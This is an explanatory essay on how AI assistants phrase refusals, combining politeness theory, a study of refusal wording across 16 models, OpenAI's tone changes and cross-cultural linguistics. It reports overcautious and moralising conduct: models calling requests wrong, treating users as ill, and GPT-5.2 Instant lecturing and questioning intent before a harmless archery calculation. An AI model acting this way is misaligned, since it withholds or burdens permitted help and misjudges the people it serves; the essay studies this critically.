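# How sympathetic wording in AI refusals is received across cultures and over repeated refusals

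## What is an empathy script, and what does a refusal do to the person refused?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decline some requests, for example because a request is dangerous or illegal, or because the assistant lacks the means to fulfil it. The refusal may include wording it does not strictly need, such as an apology, a remark that the user's situation sounds hard, or an offer of other help. Developers shape this wording in training, and the same trained model answers people in many countries. Linguists have studied for decades how people refuse one another and why they add courtesies when they do. Most of the vocabulary for discussing a machine's courtesies comes from that work.

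### Four terms

A refusal is a reply that does not deliver what the user asked for, regardless of what reason it gives or whether it says it is refusing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also classify replies by what they deliver in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how 16 AI models refuse harmful requests, because a model sometimes announces a refusal and then produces the text anyway.

Refusals between people are awkward partly because of where they fall in a conversation. Felix-Brasdefer and Bardovi-Harlig (2010), writing about how to teach refusals to language learners, point out that a refusal always responds to a request, an offer, an invitation or a suggestion. Listeners interpret almost any reply in light of what came before it, so after a request, even a change of subject can seem like an answer. People also often negotiate a refusal over several turns.

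Pushback is a reply that disagrees with the user or urges another course. An assistant can push back and still do what the user asked. For example, it may write a user's furious email to a landlord but suggest waiting a day before sending it.

An empathy script is a ready-made phrase of understanding, regret or concern that a speaker uses because the type of situation calls for it. Such phrases are much older than chatbots. VitalTalk, an organisation that trains clinicians for difficult conversations, publishes *NURSE statements for articulating empathy*, which gives doctors a model sentence for each of five moves: naming an emotion, understanding, respecting, supporting and exploring. The model sentence for naming is "It sounds like you are frustrated". AI developers have trained models to use similar phrases. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes rules for scoring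 a model's replies. Under these rules, a "hard" refusal must contain a short apology and a statement of inability, while a "soft" refusal must contain an "empathetic apology" that acknowledges the user's emotional state.

A model's refusal register is how direct, formal, apologetic, moralising or warm its refusals usually are. Unlike a script, which is a single phrase, the register is a pattern that a user would notice after twenty refusals.

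### Three things people call empathy

"Empathy" can mean feeling with somebody, as when a friend's dread before an exam becomes partly your own. It can also mean working out what state somebody is in, which a good poker player does without sharing it. A third meaning is saying words that express either, such as "that sounds awful". People often do one of these without another. A nurse at the end of a double shift, for example, may find the right words and feel nothing.

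With an empathy script, the user can count only on the words. If a speaker, human or AI, uses a phrase whenever they receive a certain type of request, the user can infer from it what type of request they made, but very little about how the speaker regards them in particular. An assistant may well have correctly inferred that this user is exhausted, but it would have produced the same sentence without that inference. This holds whether or not a language model could feel anything.

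VitalTalk advises clinicians to acknowledge what the patient is thinking. Even when their sympathy is real, it warns them not to suggest that they understand everything, because they don't.

Researchers who measure empathy in refusals mostly count phrases. CARLA, a language-research centre at the University of Minnesota, reproduces a classification of human refusals that the linguist Leslie Beebe and colleagues published in 1990. It lists the "statement of empathy", with the example "I realize you are in a difficult situation", as an adjunct, meaning a phrase that accompanies a refusal but would not be one by itself. Li and colleagues use a similar category for AI replies, and they concede that it includes both care that fits the context and formulaic concern. Such a measure gives a high empathy score to a model that uses many sympathetic phrases, without measuring how well those phrases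 fit the people who read them.

### Face

The usual explanation for sympathetic wording in refusals starts with the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1955 essay "On Face-Work". In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) describes how everyone in an encounter takes a "line", a pattern of behaviour that conveys how they see the situation and the people in it, especially themselves. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through that line. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a letter is claiming, without thinking about it, to be a reasonable person making a reasonable request.

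Goffman expects people to feel little when an encounter confirms an image of themselves they have long taken for granted, good when it gives them a better face than they expected, and hurt when it gives them a worse one. Nobody can secure face alone, since it is "on loan" from society and other people can withdraw it.

People therefore protect one another's face as well as their own. Each accepts the other's line for the time being, and Goffman calls this a "working" acceptance, based more on temporary lip service than on real agreement. This matters for any complaint that scripted sympathy is fake, because much of the ordinary courtesy between people was never a report of feeling. People can also disagree openly within this arrangement if each side's wording shows respect for the other, which is roughly what tactful pushback is.

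Goffman was describing people, mostly in what he called "our Anglo-American society", though he took the idea of "giving face" to somebody from Chinese usage. He meant his account to cover "mediated" contact as well as meetings in person, so it can apply to typed conversations. He did not consider cases where the other participant is software.

In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) built a theory of politeness on this idea. They drew on three unrelated languages (English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico) and presented the theory as universal, though critics object that its picture of the person is Western. They split face into two wants. Positive face is the wish to be valued, and in particular to have others find one's wants desirable. Negative face is the wish to act without being impeded; "negative" doesn't mean bad here. A face-threatening act is anything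 said or done that endangers either want.

A refusal threatens both kinds of face. According to Li and colleagues, it rejects an expectation that the requester has openly expressed, which threatens positive face, and constrains what the requester was planning to do, which threatens negative face. An assistant's refusal disrupts a plan that relied on the assistant, even if the user can still write the text by hand. The threat to negative face is greater when the user has few alternatives, as may be the case for someone who asked for help because they cannot write a formal letter in the language of the country they live in.

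The wording around the refusal also threatens face. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. Suggestions and offers, even kind ones, threaten negative face because they steer the hearer towards something other than what they wanted. Apologies, hedges and explanations reduce the threat to the hearer, but the speaker loses some face by using them.

### How serious is the threat?

Brown and Levinson estimate the weight of a face-threatening act x by adding three things together:

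Wₓ = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + Rₓ

S is the speaker and H is the hearer. When an AI assistant refuses a request, S is the assistant and H is the user. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, quotes the definitions of D and P from the 1987 edition of the theory. D is social distance, a symmetric measure of how similar or different S and H are, which often reflects how frequently they deal with each other. P is H's power over S, the degree to which H can impose their own plans and self-evaluation at the expense of S's. R is the ranking of the imposition, or how serious this kind of act is in the culture concerned.

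The greater the weight, the more a speaker softens the message. When the weight is small, people speak plainly. As it grows, they turn to positive politeness (liking, common ground, sympathy), then negative politeness (apology, deference, hedging), then a hint they could later disown, and finally silence. An assistant that has to make its refusal clear cannot use hints or silence, so it is left with the sympathy and apology that make up empathy scripts.

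In an invented example with each term scored from 1 to 5, an office worker who refuses to swap shifts with the colleague at the next desk might face D = 1, P = 1 and R = 2, a weight of 4. If the director asks for the same swap, R stays at 2, but D might be 4 and P might be 5, so the weight is 11. Goffman reports a senior British civil servant's cynical version of the same rule: when the public interest requires removing a junior clerk, nobody needs to consider the clerk's feelings, but a Permanent Secretary's feelings are "a principal element in the situation".

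If the same two colleagues worked in a society where refusing a workmate is a grave matter, R would rise from 2 to 5 and the weight from 4 to 7, with the relationship unchanged. *#130 ポライトネスについて(2)* (2025), a Japanese blog post, summarises a 2002 work in which the linguist Usami answers the charge that the theory ignores culture. Usami argues that R already accounts for it. Power and distance, the other two terms, can also vary. Spencer-Oatey reports that in her earlier study, British and Chinese tutors and postgraduates had significantly different ideas of how much power and distance a typical tutor–student relationship involves.

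So the charge fails in its simplest form. But the formula provides no way to fill in its values. Somebody would have to find out how grave it is to turn down a particular request in Osaka or in Leeds. A flexible R also doesn't help if people in the two cities differ about what face is, because the formula takes the two face wants as given.

D (distance) and P (power) are hard to estimate when one party is a machine. Spencer-Oatey found that linguists had used "distance" to mean at least six different things: social similarity, frequency of contact, length of acquaintance, familiarity, like-mindedness, and liking. These tend to go together between old friends, but a person may have daily contact with an assistant and little similarity to it. Familiarity may also be one-sided, if the software keeps a record of past chats while the user knows next to nothing about the software. D can't represent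 that difference because it is symmetric by definition.

Power is even harder to apply. A user can give an assistant orders all day, leave mid-sentence and cancel the subscription, which suggests a high P. But when the assistant refuses, the user cannot impose their plan, which is a low P by the definition. It is also doubtful that an assistant has plans or a self-evaluation to override.

One way out is to treat the assistant as somebody's representative, which Brown and Levinson's definition of distance allows. If it represents the company that made it, the user is a customer facing a corporation, so D is large and P is small. If it is more like a personal servant, D is small and P is large. On the invented scale these come to 5 + 1 and 1 + 5, so the formula prescribes the same amount of softening for both, though hardly anyone would word a bank's refusal and a servant's refusal the same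 way.

### A worked example: the sick note

A user asks an assistant to write a sick note in a doctor's name. The assistant replies: "I understand how stressful this is. I'm sorry, but I can't write this. I can help you write to your employer." Linguists divide such a reply into refusal components, parts that each serve a function, which they call "semantic formulas".

| Words | Component | What it does for the user's face | What it costs |
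|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how stressful this is." | Statement of empathy | Treats the user's wish as understandable (positive face) | Claims knowledge of a feeling the user never mentioned |
| "I'm sorry, but" | Apology or regret | Admits that the user is losing something (both kinds of face) | Between people, some of the speaker's own standing |
| "I can't write this." | Direct refusal | Spares the user false hope, and does not accuse | Carries the main threat to both kinds of face, and gives no reason |
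| "I can help you write to your employer." | Offer of an alternative | Treats the user as someone with a legitimate need (positive face) | Replaces the user's plan with another (negative face) |

The opening sentence is the empathy script. This user asked for a document and didn't mention stress. They may be in bed with flu and unable to get an appointment, or they may want a long weekend, and the sentence suits the first case much better. VitalTalk advises clinicians to slightly understate an emotion when they name it, so "this sounds awkward" would be a safer guess than "stressful".

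Sympathy can also increase the threat. Li and colleagues describe a model's reply to a user who had asked where to stab someone to paralyse them. The model refused, then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. The researchers interpret such concern as a disguised judgement because it treats the request as a symptom, but they did not test how users react. A milder version in the sick-note case would be "I'm worried about what is driving you to do this."

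eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, a University of Southampton teaching page on Brown and Levinson, lists apologies among the acts that threaten the speaker's own positive face. People who apologise lower themselves slightly, and this is part of what makes an apology valuable to the hearer. It is unclear whether an assistant has any standing in the conversation to lose. If it has none, its "I'm sorry" lacks that part of an apology's value.

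The words "I can't write this" are the actual refusal. Without them, the user would have sympathy, regret and an offer, and might reasonably keep waiting for the note. "Can't" is gentler than "won't" because it attributes the refusal to a limit on the speaker, but it is not quite accurate, since a model that regularly writes letters is able to write this one.

The reply also leaves out a reason, and according to Li and colleagues, the choice of reason determines who takes the blame. "I have no way of knowing whether you were ill" leaves the blame with the assistant, "my guidelines rule this out" shifts it to the company, and "that would be forging a doctor's statement" puts it on the user. The user learns most about what is wrong with the request from the last reason, but it is also the hardest on their positive face. A model with a blunter register might reply with only "No" and that sentence.

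The closing offer addresses the user's underlying goal, which is probably to have the employer excuse the absence. It may also hint that the user should have been honest with the employer. Li and colleagues distinguish offers like this from alternatives that the model provides immediately, which here could be a drafted message to the employer or an explanation of how to get a genuine certificate. A reply that included either alternative would still be a refusal. If the assistant instead supplied the general layout of a sick note, with the doctor's name, diagnosis and signature left blank, that would be partial compliance, which means delivering a safe or general part of the request and withholding the harmful detail.

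## How do AI models word their refusals, in English and in other languages?

The invented reply to the sick-note request contained sympathy, an apology and an offer of help. When AI models refuse harmful requests today, their replies usually include an offer of help but no apology, and far more often include a statement that the request is wrong than an expression of sympathy. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six developers and classified the replies.

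### What 2,461 refusals contained

Of the prompts, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set that covers many kinds of harmful request, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of messages that real people typed to chatbots. The prompts' subjects range from violent crime and self-harm to defamation and specialised advice. The models did what the prompt asked in 17% of the 3,200 replies and did part of it in 4%. In another 2%, the provider's safety filter blocked the exchange, so a user would have seen no words from the model. The other 77%, or 2,461 replies, were refusals, and the percentages below are shares of those refusals.

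The classification has three layers. Layer 0 records whether the reply complied fully, partially or not at all. Layer 1 records the main reason given for a refusal, which may be ethics, the company's rules or a lack of ability, or records that no reason was given. If there are several reasons, the one closest to the words of refusal is treated as the main one. Layer 2 records the wording. A refusal is explicit if it directly negates the action ("I won't write that") and implicit if the user has to infer it ("I don't feel comfortable"). Either kind may also contain any of eleven further features, such as an apology, a hedge or an alternative.

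The models gave ethics as the main reason in 70% of refusals, the company's rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. The other 23% gave no reason. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. The models offered some other help in 55% of refusals and actually provided some in 39%. None of the 16 models hedged. The researchers' practice examples include one hedged refusal, from a small older model, Vicuna-7B. It began with "Hmmm" and said it wasn't sure it could answer.

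Li and colleagues conclude that the models protect their own image as moral authorities at the user's expense. That conclusion is open to doubt because the ethics category is wide. One of its examples is "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone", which names a harm without commenting on the user. A narrower category, "negative stance", covers only replies that call the request wrong, but a single clause is enough, and the study doesn't measure how long the criticism is. The criticism can also be accurate, as when a reply says it is illegal to make malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's devices, which one prompt requested.

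The labels also vary in reliability. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand, and GPT-5.5 then classified all 3,200. They compared its labels with their own using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.93 for both apologies and sympathy, but only 0.59 for "normative suggestion", where a reply recommends another course as the more decent one. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the same coding, it found just 6 of the 20 normative suggestions that the humans had marked. The counts of normative suggestions are therefore rough, unlike the reliable counts of apologies and sympathetic phrases.

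The researchers repeated the exercise in August 2026 with 13 of the models and 262 prompts, 124 of them new, and found the same overall pattern. The rate of a given feature in a given model changed by 3.4 percentage points on average.

### The decline of the apology

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%. The table gives the results of Li and colleagues for nine of the 16 models, as percentages of each model's refusals.

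| Model | Apologises | Expresses sympathy or concern | Calls the request wrong | Offers other help | Provides other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 14 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4 | 7 | 61 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40 | 15 | 88 | 76 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 14 | 78 | 56 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 35 | 91 | 13 | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 25 | 11 | 78 | 56 | 33 |
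| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 5 | 11 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 20 | 72 | 52 | 45 |

GPT-4o's refusals contained little besides the apology. It gave no reason in 92% of them, and most of those were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." If GPT-5.3 refused to write the sick note in its usual manner, it might say: "I can't write a fake doctor's note, because that would be forgery. I can help you write to your employer." This reply leaves out the apology and adds a reason and an offer of help, though the reason puts the blame on the request. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether users prefer this kind of refusal.

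The decline in apologies occurred at two American companies and isn't universal. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, never apologised and used stock phrases such as "I can't fulfill that request." Models of the same generation can also differ. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B apologised in 61% of refusals, and Qwen3 8B in 14%.

Sympathy did not become more common in refusals as apologies disappeared. OpenAI's rate of sympathetic wording went from 7% to 14% and back to 7% over three models, and Anthropic's two Sonnet models barely differ. Li and colleagues ask whether the companies wanted firmer refusals or whether apologies disappeared as a side effect of training for something else. Model replies alone can't show which explanation is right.

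### When concern sounds like a diagnosis

Sympathy and condemnation often come together. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals expressed sympathy or concern 35% of the time and called the request wrong 91% of the time, both higher rates than any other model's.

Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic and the least condemning, but about 40% of them still presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues consider this a serious fault because people who think about harming themselves often already feel ashamed and, under clinical guidance, professionals should not judge them.

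Sympathy or concern appeared in 23% of refusals concerning sex crimes, compared with 8% of those concerning hate speech. This is partly because the measure counts concern that implies the user is ill or deviant, like the advice to the user who asked about stabbing. When a user asked for chatrooms that distribute child sexual abuse material, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 refused and then recommended a confidential helpline for people "struggling with attraction to children". Li and colleagues expect this kind of concern to provoke some users into arguing.

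There is still a case for offering the helpline, since some people who send that request need it and the model's sentence begins with "if". A content moderator or crime researcher may well read the same sentence as an accusation. Li and colleagues give examples of this kind of concern but do not count them, and the idea that it provokes people is an untested prediction from politeness theory.

Their prompts also leave out most of the refusals people meet in daily life. Every prompt was harmful by design, and the ones from real users were single messages in English. Nobody asked a model to open a broken link or give an opinion it had no basis for. The nearest category, specialised advice, had ten prompts, and the models refused them only 47% of the time.

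### Too much comfort in ordinary chat

In everyday conversation, however, users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, was overbearing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), an announcement from March, acknowledges this, saying that the model could sound "cringe" and made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. The new model was to use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

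In one of OpenAI's before-and-after examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant first assured the user that they were "not broken", though the user had never suggested otherwise. This is a clear example of an empathy script, a stock phrase prompted by the topic of loneliness. OpenAI calls the line unnecessary and unhelpful, and praises GPT-5.3 Instant for going straight to the answer. But the newer reply offers similar reassurance further down, including "You might not be the problem" and, near the end, "Not a personal failure."

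In another example, a user asked for trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant said yes, then explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, and asked whether this was for a game, a story, physics homework or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the weight of the arrow and began calculating. What the model agrees to do changed at least as much as its tone, though OpenAI, which had promised fewer "moralizing preambles", presents the difference as a matter of tone. A user who prefers the second reply may simply be pleased to get the calculation.

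Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.3, which called the request wrong in 61% of its refusals. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement, which was about questions the model should answer, whereas Li and colleagues used requests it should refuse. Taken together, the two sources describe a model that comforted people who only wanted information but offered little comfort when it refused a request.

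OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's tone several times between January and May 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-5.2 Instant became "more conversational" in January and "more measured and grounded in tone" less than three weeks later. An update on 16 March cut teasers such as "If you want…" from the ends of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the default model released in May gives shorter answers with fewer emojis while "keeping the warmth and personality" that people enjoy. Reporting on that release, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) says that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can set off a backlash.

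Two later changes concern pushback. Since 24 June, GPT-5.5 Instant is supposed to adapt when a user objects to an answer, instead of repeating its original approach. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a model that offers a correction when "simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". The model also keeps the same tone in quick and slow answers, whereas users could previously feel that a different model had taken over. The October release notes entry on GPT-6 is about visual layouts and speed.

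All of this is OpenAI's own description of its products. In the March announcement, OpenAI gives percentages for the drop in factual errors, but for tone it gives only examples it chose. The record does show how often a model's tone can change. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout the first half of 2026 encountered at least six versions of its tone, and a study of how people receive that tone describes only the version its participants saw.

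### How training sets the tone

The most direct way to give a model a register is to train it on example replies. Developers collect sample requests with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the words of those answers when it gets similar requests. If most of the sample refusals begin with "I'm sorry, but", most of the model's refusals will too, even for requests the examples didn't cover.

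Developers also use human ratings. Raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, which gives every reply a score r. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This method can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-constant behaviour. Suppose that raters choose the apologetic version of a refusal 60% of the time, and that the assistant initially apologises in half its refusals. The two versions then differ in score by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is the weight of the penalty, training that runs to its optimum multiplies the odds of an apology by e^(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, that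 is a factor of about 58, and the trained assistant apologises in 98% of its refusals.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. A model could come to apologise almost every time it refuses, or almost never, without anyone at the company having decided that it should. Training averages the raters' preferences and then exaggerates them, and the result is the tone that everyone else receives.

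Developers can also set the wording of refusals through written rules. The rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* required a short apology in every "hard" refusal, and GPT-4o, released in the same year, apologised in 94% of its refusals. This is consistent with the rules having caused the apologies, but it is weak evidence, because Claude Opus 3, from a different company, Anthropic, apologised about as often at the time.

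A company can also change a model's tone without retraining it. The January change to GPT-5.2 Instant was an edit to its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. A company can make such an edit in an afternoon, and it applies to every conversation that starts afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against moralising in the general rules they publish for their models. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, models should refuse without preaching or accusing, since the user may have an innocent purpose. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists ways a cautious reply can go wrong, including assuming bad intent unnecessarily, adding too many caveats, and lecturing people who didn't ask for moral guidance. Under the same document, Claude should also tell users when it isn't helping, even if it doesn't explain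 why, so that they can look elsewhere.

These rules seem at odds with the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 called the request wrong in 82% of its refusals. Anthropic could reply that the prompts in that study were harmful, so the model wasn't making unnecessary accusations. Borderline cases, such as the sick note, are harder because a rule against unnecessary accusation leaves the model to judge what is necessary.

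### First words in other languages

Research on the wording of refusals outside English is scarce. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the inner workings of models, provides some clues. To detect refusals quickly, the researchers looked for opening words that were frequent in replies to harmful prompts and distinguished them from replies to harmless ones. They did this for three small open models, using English prompts and machine translations.

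| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I, As | I, It | I |
| German | Es, Ich | Ich | Ich |
| Russian | Я, И | Я, Из | Я |
| Chinese | 我 | 我, 很 | 我 |
| Japanese | 申し, 私は | 申し訳, 私は | 私は |
| Korean | 죄 | 죄 | 저 |

The German *Ich*, the Russian *Я* and the Chinese *我* all mean "I". In Japanese and Korean, two of the three models began their refusals with an apology. The Japanese *申し訳* (mōshiwake) starts a formal apology that literally means "there is no excuse", and the Korean *죄* (joe) starts *joesonghamnida*, a formal "I'm sorry". Llama 3.1 began with "I" in both languages, using the humble form *저* (jeo) in Korean.

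The first words of refusals can't show whether these models apologize more in Japanese than in English. "I" begins both "I can't help with that" and "I'm sorry". The German *Es* may well begin *Es tut mir leid* ("I'm sorry"), the Russian *Из* *Извините* ("excuse me"), and the Chinese *很* *很抱歉* ("very sorry"). Japanese and Korean speakers commonly leave out the subject of a sentence, so an apology in those languages shows up in the first word, while in English it comes after the pronoun. A fair comparison would have to count apologies anywhere in the reply, as Li and colleagues did for English.

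Llama 3.1 8B is the only model with evidence from both English and other languages. It never apologised in the English test, and it didn't open with an apology in Japanese or Korean. This is consistent with a developer's habits carrying over from English into other languages, but a single model is weak evidence.

Opening words also don't show other parts of a register. Wang and colleagues print Gemma 2's replies to a request for a campaign mocking overweight people. The English reply began "I cannot fulfill your request", and the German one began "Ich kann und werde dir dabei nicht helfen" ("I can't and won't help you with that"). The German is firmer, and it addresses the user with the informal *dir* rather than the formal *Ihnen*. English doesn't have this distinction, and the eleven features that Li and colleagues counted don't include it.

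There is no data for the large commercial assistants, but OpenAI lists as a limitation of GPT-5.3 Instant that ChatGPT's style in languages such as Japanese and Korean "can sound stilted or overly literal". The remark is about replies in general, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they are too stiff, too familiar or just visibly translated. All three small models used the Japanese opening *私は* ("I", with a particle that marks the topic), which could be a sign of visible translation. It is correct Japanese, but a native speaker would often leave it out, so a refusal that starts with it can read as if it were translated from English.

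## How do people say no in different languages and cultures?

A refusal can be correct Japanese and still read like a translation, but only someone who knows how Japanese speakers normally refuse will notice. Linguists have compared refusals across languages for about fifty years. They studied refusals between people, mostly students, and asked what people would say far more often than how they would react to a refusal. Their research supports some familiar generalisations, such as that Japanese refusals are apologetic, and casts doubt on others.

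### Collecting and coding refusals

Linguists get most of their evidence from discourse completion tests, questionnaires that describe a situation and leave a blank for the participant's answer. Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz, who published the 1990 classification that includes the "statement of empathy", designed a test that later researchers reused. It has twelve situations, three each of requests, invitations, offers and suggestions. In each set of three, the participant turns down someone of higher status, an equal and someone of lower status. For example, a worker asks the participant for a pay rise, a boss invites them to a party, and a cleaning woman offers to pay for a vase she has broken. Only a refusal fits the blank, but the instructions avoid the word "refusal" so as not to influence the answers.

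The researchers then divide each answer into components, as with the sick-note refusal. In *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, Takahashi and Beebe count "I refuse", "no" and "I can't" as direct refusals. Indirect components include regret, wishes, excuses, alternatives, promises, statements of principle and attempts to talk the other person out of the request. Positive opinions ("I'd love to"), thanks, statements of empathy and fillers such as "well" are adjuncts. This coding lets researchers compare which components two groups use, how often, and in what order.

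People answering a questionnaire have time to think, and nobody replies to them. In a role play, two participants act out the situation, so the refusal can develop over several turns. The choice of method affects the results. In *I Refuse You!*, Sadler and Eröz describe an earlier study in which telephone calls designed to provoke disagreement produced more elaboration and negotiation than a questionnaire did.

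Researchers can observe real conversations instead of using written questionnaires or role-play, but they have to wait for somebody to refuse something. Refusals happen regularly in academic advising. CARLA's *American English Refusals* summarises a 1991 study by Bardovi-Harlig and Hartford of American graduate students who rejected their advisers' suggestions. The students most often gave an explanation, and next most often an alternative. Some asked questions such as "Is it possible not to take it?", which an adviser could take for a refusal or for a real question. A questionnaire can't show whether an adviser would misunderstand the answer, because no adviser takes part.

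### Where "I'm sorry" goes

Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz found that Americans typically began with a positive opinion, then expressed regret, then gave an excuse. Japanese speakers refusing an equal tended to skip the positive opinion and start with an apology or regret, followed by an excuse. Japanese speakers also varied regret with status, expressing it more often than Americans did to superiors and less often to subordinates. Americans respond to status too, but according to CARLA, they speak to superiors and subordinates in much the same way and to equals differently.

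Takahashi and Beebe gave the same test to 20 Japanese people writing in Japanese, 20 Americans writing in English, and 40 Japanese learners writing in English. The table shows how many times the average person in the first two groups used each component across the twelve situations.

| Component | Japanese | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse or reason | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 3.1 |
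| Avoidance (hedging, a joke, a change of subject) | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Alternative | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Positive opinion | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Thanks | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Empathy | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The Americans and the Japanese both gave reasons far more often than they did anything else. The Americans refused directly about twice as often as the Japanese, who avoided the issue almost three times as often as the Americans.

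The last row is the most relevant to empathy scripts. When Japanese participants refused an employee's pay rise, they often opened with a positive opinion or a sentence like "I understand your situation". The Americans never opened that refusal with empathy, although an assistant's "I understand how stressful this is" sounds like standard American customer service. Japanese participants didn't express empathy often either, doing so less than once per person across twelve refusals, and in the pay-rise case they were speaking as a boss.

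The average American in this study expressed regret in about one of every four refusals. That figure includes refusals of offers, where there is less to be sorry about, so refusals of requests are a fairer comparison with the models. The ten Americans whom Sadler and Eröz tested expressed regret in 13 of 30 refused requests, or 43%. OpenAI and Anthropic models went from apologising almost every time to almost never, and neither extreme matches how these Americans refuse. However, the models were refusing harmful requests, such as requests for malware, which people in the human studies did not have to refuse.

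In Chinese refusals, regret tends to come at the end. CARLA's *Chinese Refusals* summarises a 1995 study by Chen, Ye and Zhang, who found that reasons made up about a third of the refusal strategies and alternatives were the next most common. Speakers usually gave a reason and then offered an alternative. The reason tends to be a prior commitment outside the speaker's control, so that the refusal doesn't look like a preference and neither side loses face.

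In this account, the formula "I'm sorry" means that the speaker can't change the situation and that there is nothing more to negotiate. Someone who is sincerely sorry should suggest an alternative, and Chinese parents teach their children to do so. A literal Chinese translation of "I'm sorry, but I can't do that. I can help you with something else" therefore closes the negotiation and then reopens it. The Chinese study covers only refusals between people, so it doesn't show whether this would bother readers if a machine did it.

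### Honest or impolite?

In *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, Ebsworth and Kodama (2011) had eight pairs of American women and eight pairs of Japanese women act out a refused request in their own languages, then interviewed them. In both groups, a successful refusal took several turns and many fillers and hedges. The Americans often proposed another plan and talked about the importance of honesty. The Japanese women often postponed an answer and let the other person infer the refusal. The Japanese informants found some of the American refusals impolite, while the Americans saw the postponement as a problem.

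If "let me think about it" means no, a listener who takes it for a maybe will wait for an answer that isn't coming. Takahashi and Beebe tell a famous story about a similar misunderstanding. President Nixon asked Prime Minister Sato to restrict Japanese textile exports, and Sato replied "Zensho shimasu", which the interpreter translated as "I'll take care of it". When a politician says this, it is a polite refusal, and Nixon was furious when nothing happened. Takahashi and Beebe date the exchange to 1974, two years after Sato left office, so the story is a useful illustration but not a reliable historical account.

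Promising to think about a request is a poor way for an assistant to refuse it. A colleague who says this may really reconsider overnight, and both sides can pretend that the question is still open. An assistant that makes the promise and then does nothing has misled the user, even a Japanese user who understands the convention. It can still give reasons, suggest alternatives and apologize, as Japanese speakers also do.

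### How solid are the differences?

The samples are small, and a group's "typical" refusal may include components that most of the group didn't use. Takahashi and Beebe included a component in a group's typical order if at least 40% of the group used it, which is eight people in a group of twenty. Sadler and Eröz found fifteen studies of refusals and noted that apparently none had been replicated.

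*Indirectness in Request Refusals* (Yasui, 2005), a master's thesis, is fairly close to a replication with a larger sample. Yasui had 125 American and 94 Japanese students write replies to a boss or a co-worker who wanted help with a computer, then coded the replies with a scheme based partly on the 1990 classification.

Yasui also found that Japanese participants apologised significantly more often than Americans, usually at the start, and tended to apologise again at the end. However, they opened with an apology whether they were answering the boss or the co-worker. Japanese excuses had been vaguer than American ones in the 1990 study, but Yasui found no significant difference. On a scale from 1 (general) to 3 (specific), the Japanese excuses averaged 2.17 and the American ones 2.05. Only six Japanese and two American participants expressed empathy.

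The students' general preferences did not predict their refusals well. Americans reported a stronger preference for direct communication (4.56 against 4.02 on a seven-point scale), yet the two groups chose largely similar components. The Americans were more likely to agree to help, at least partly or later. More of the Japanese refused, and they used more components to soften the refusal. Yasui had expected the Japanese students to be more likely to agree, on the theory that members of a collectivist culture would be keener to cooperate. The study tested only one request, to repair the boss's computer, so it can't show whether the difference would hold for other favours. Yasui also suspects that the scenario limited the kinds of excuse people could give.

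Sadler and Eröz found little difference between nationalities in how people refused. They tested ten American, ten Lao and ten Turkish speakers, all writing in English, and each group used excuses or explanations more than any other component of a refusal. But the similarity may come partly from who took part. The Turkish speakers were graduate students in Arizona, and the Lao speakers were immigrants or students in the United States, so both groups had time to pick up American habits.

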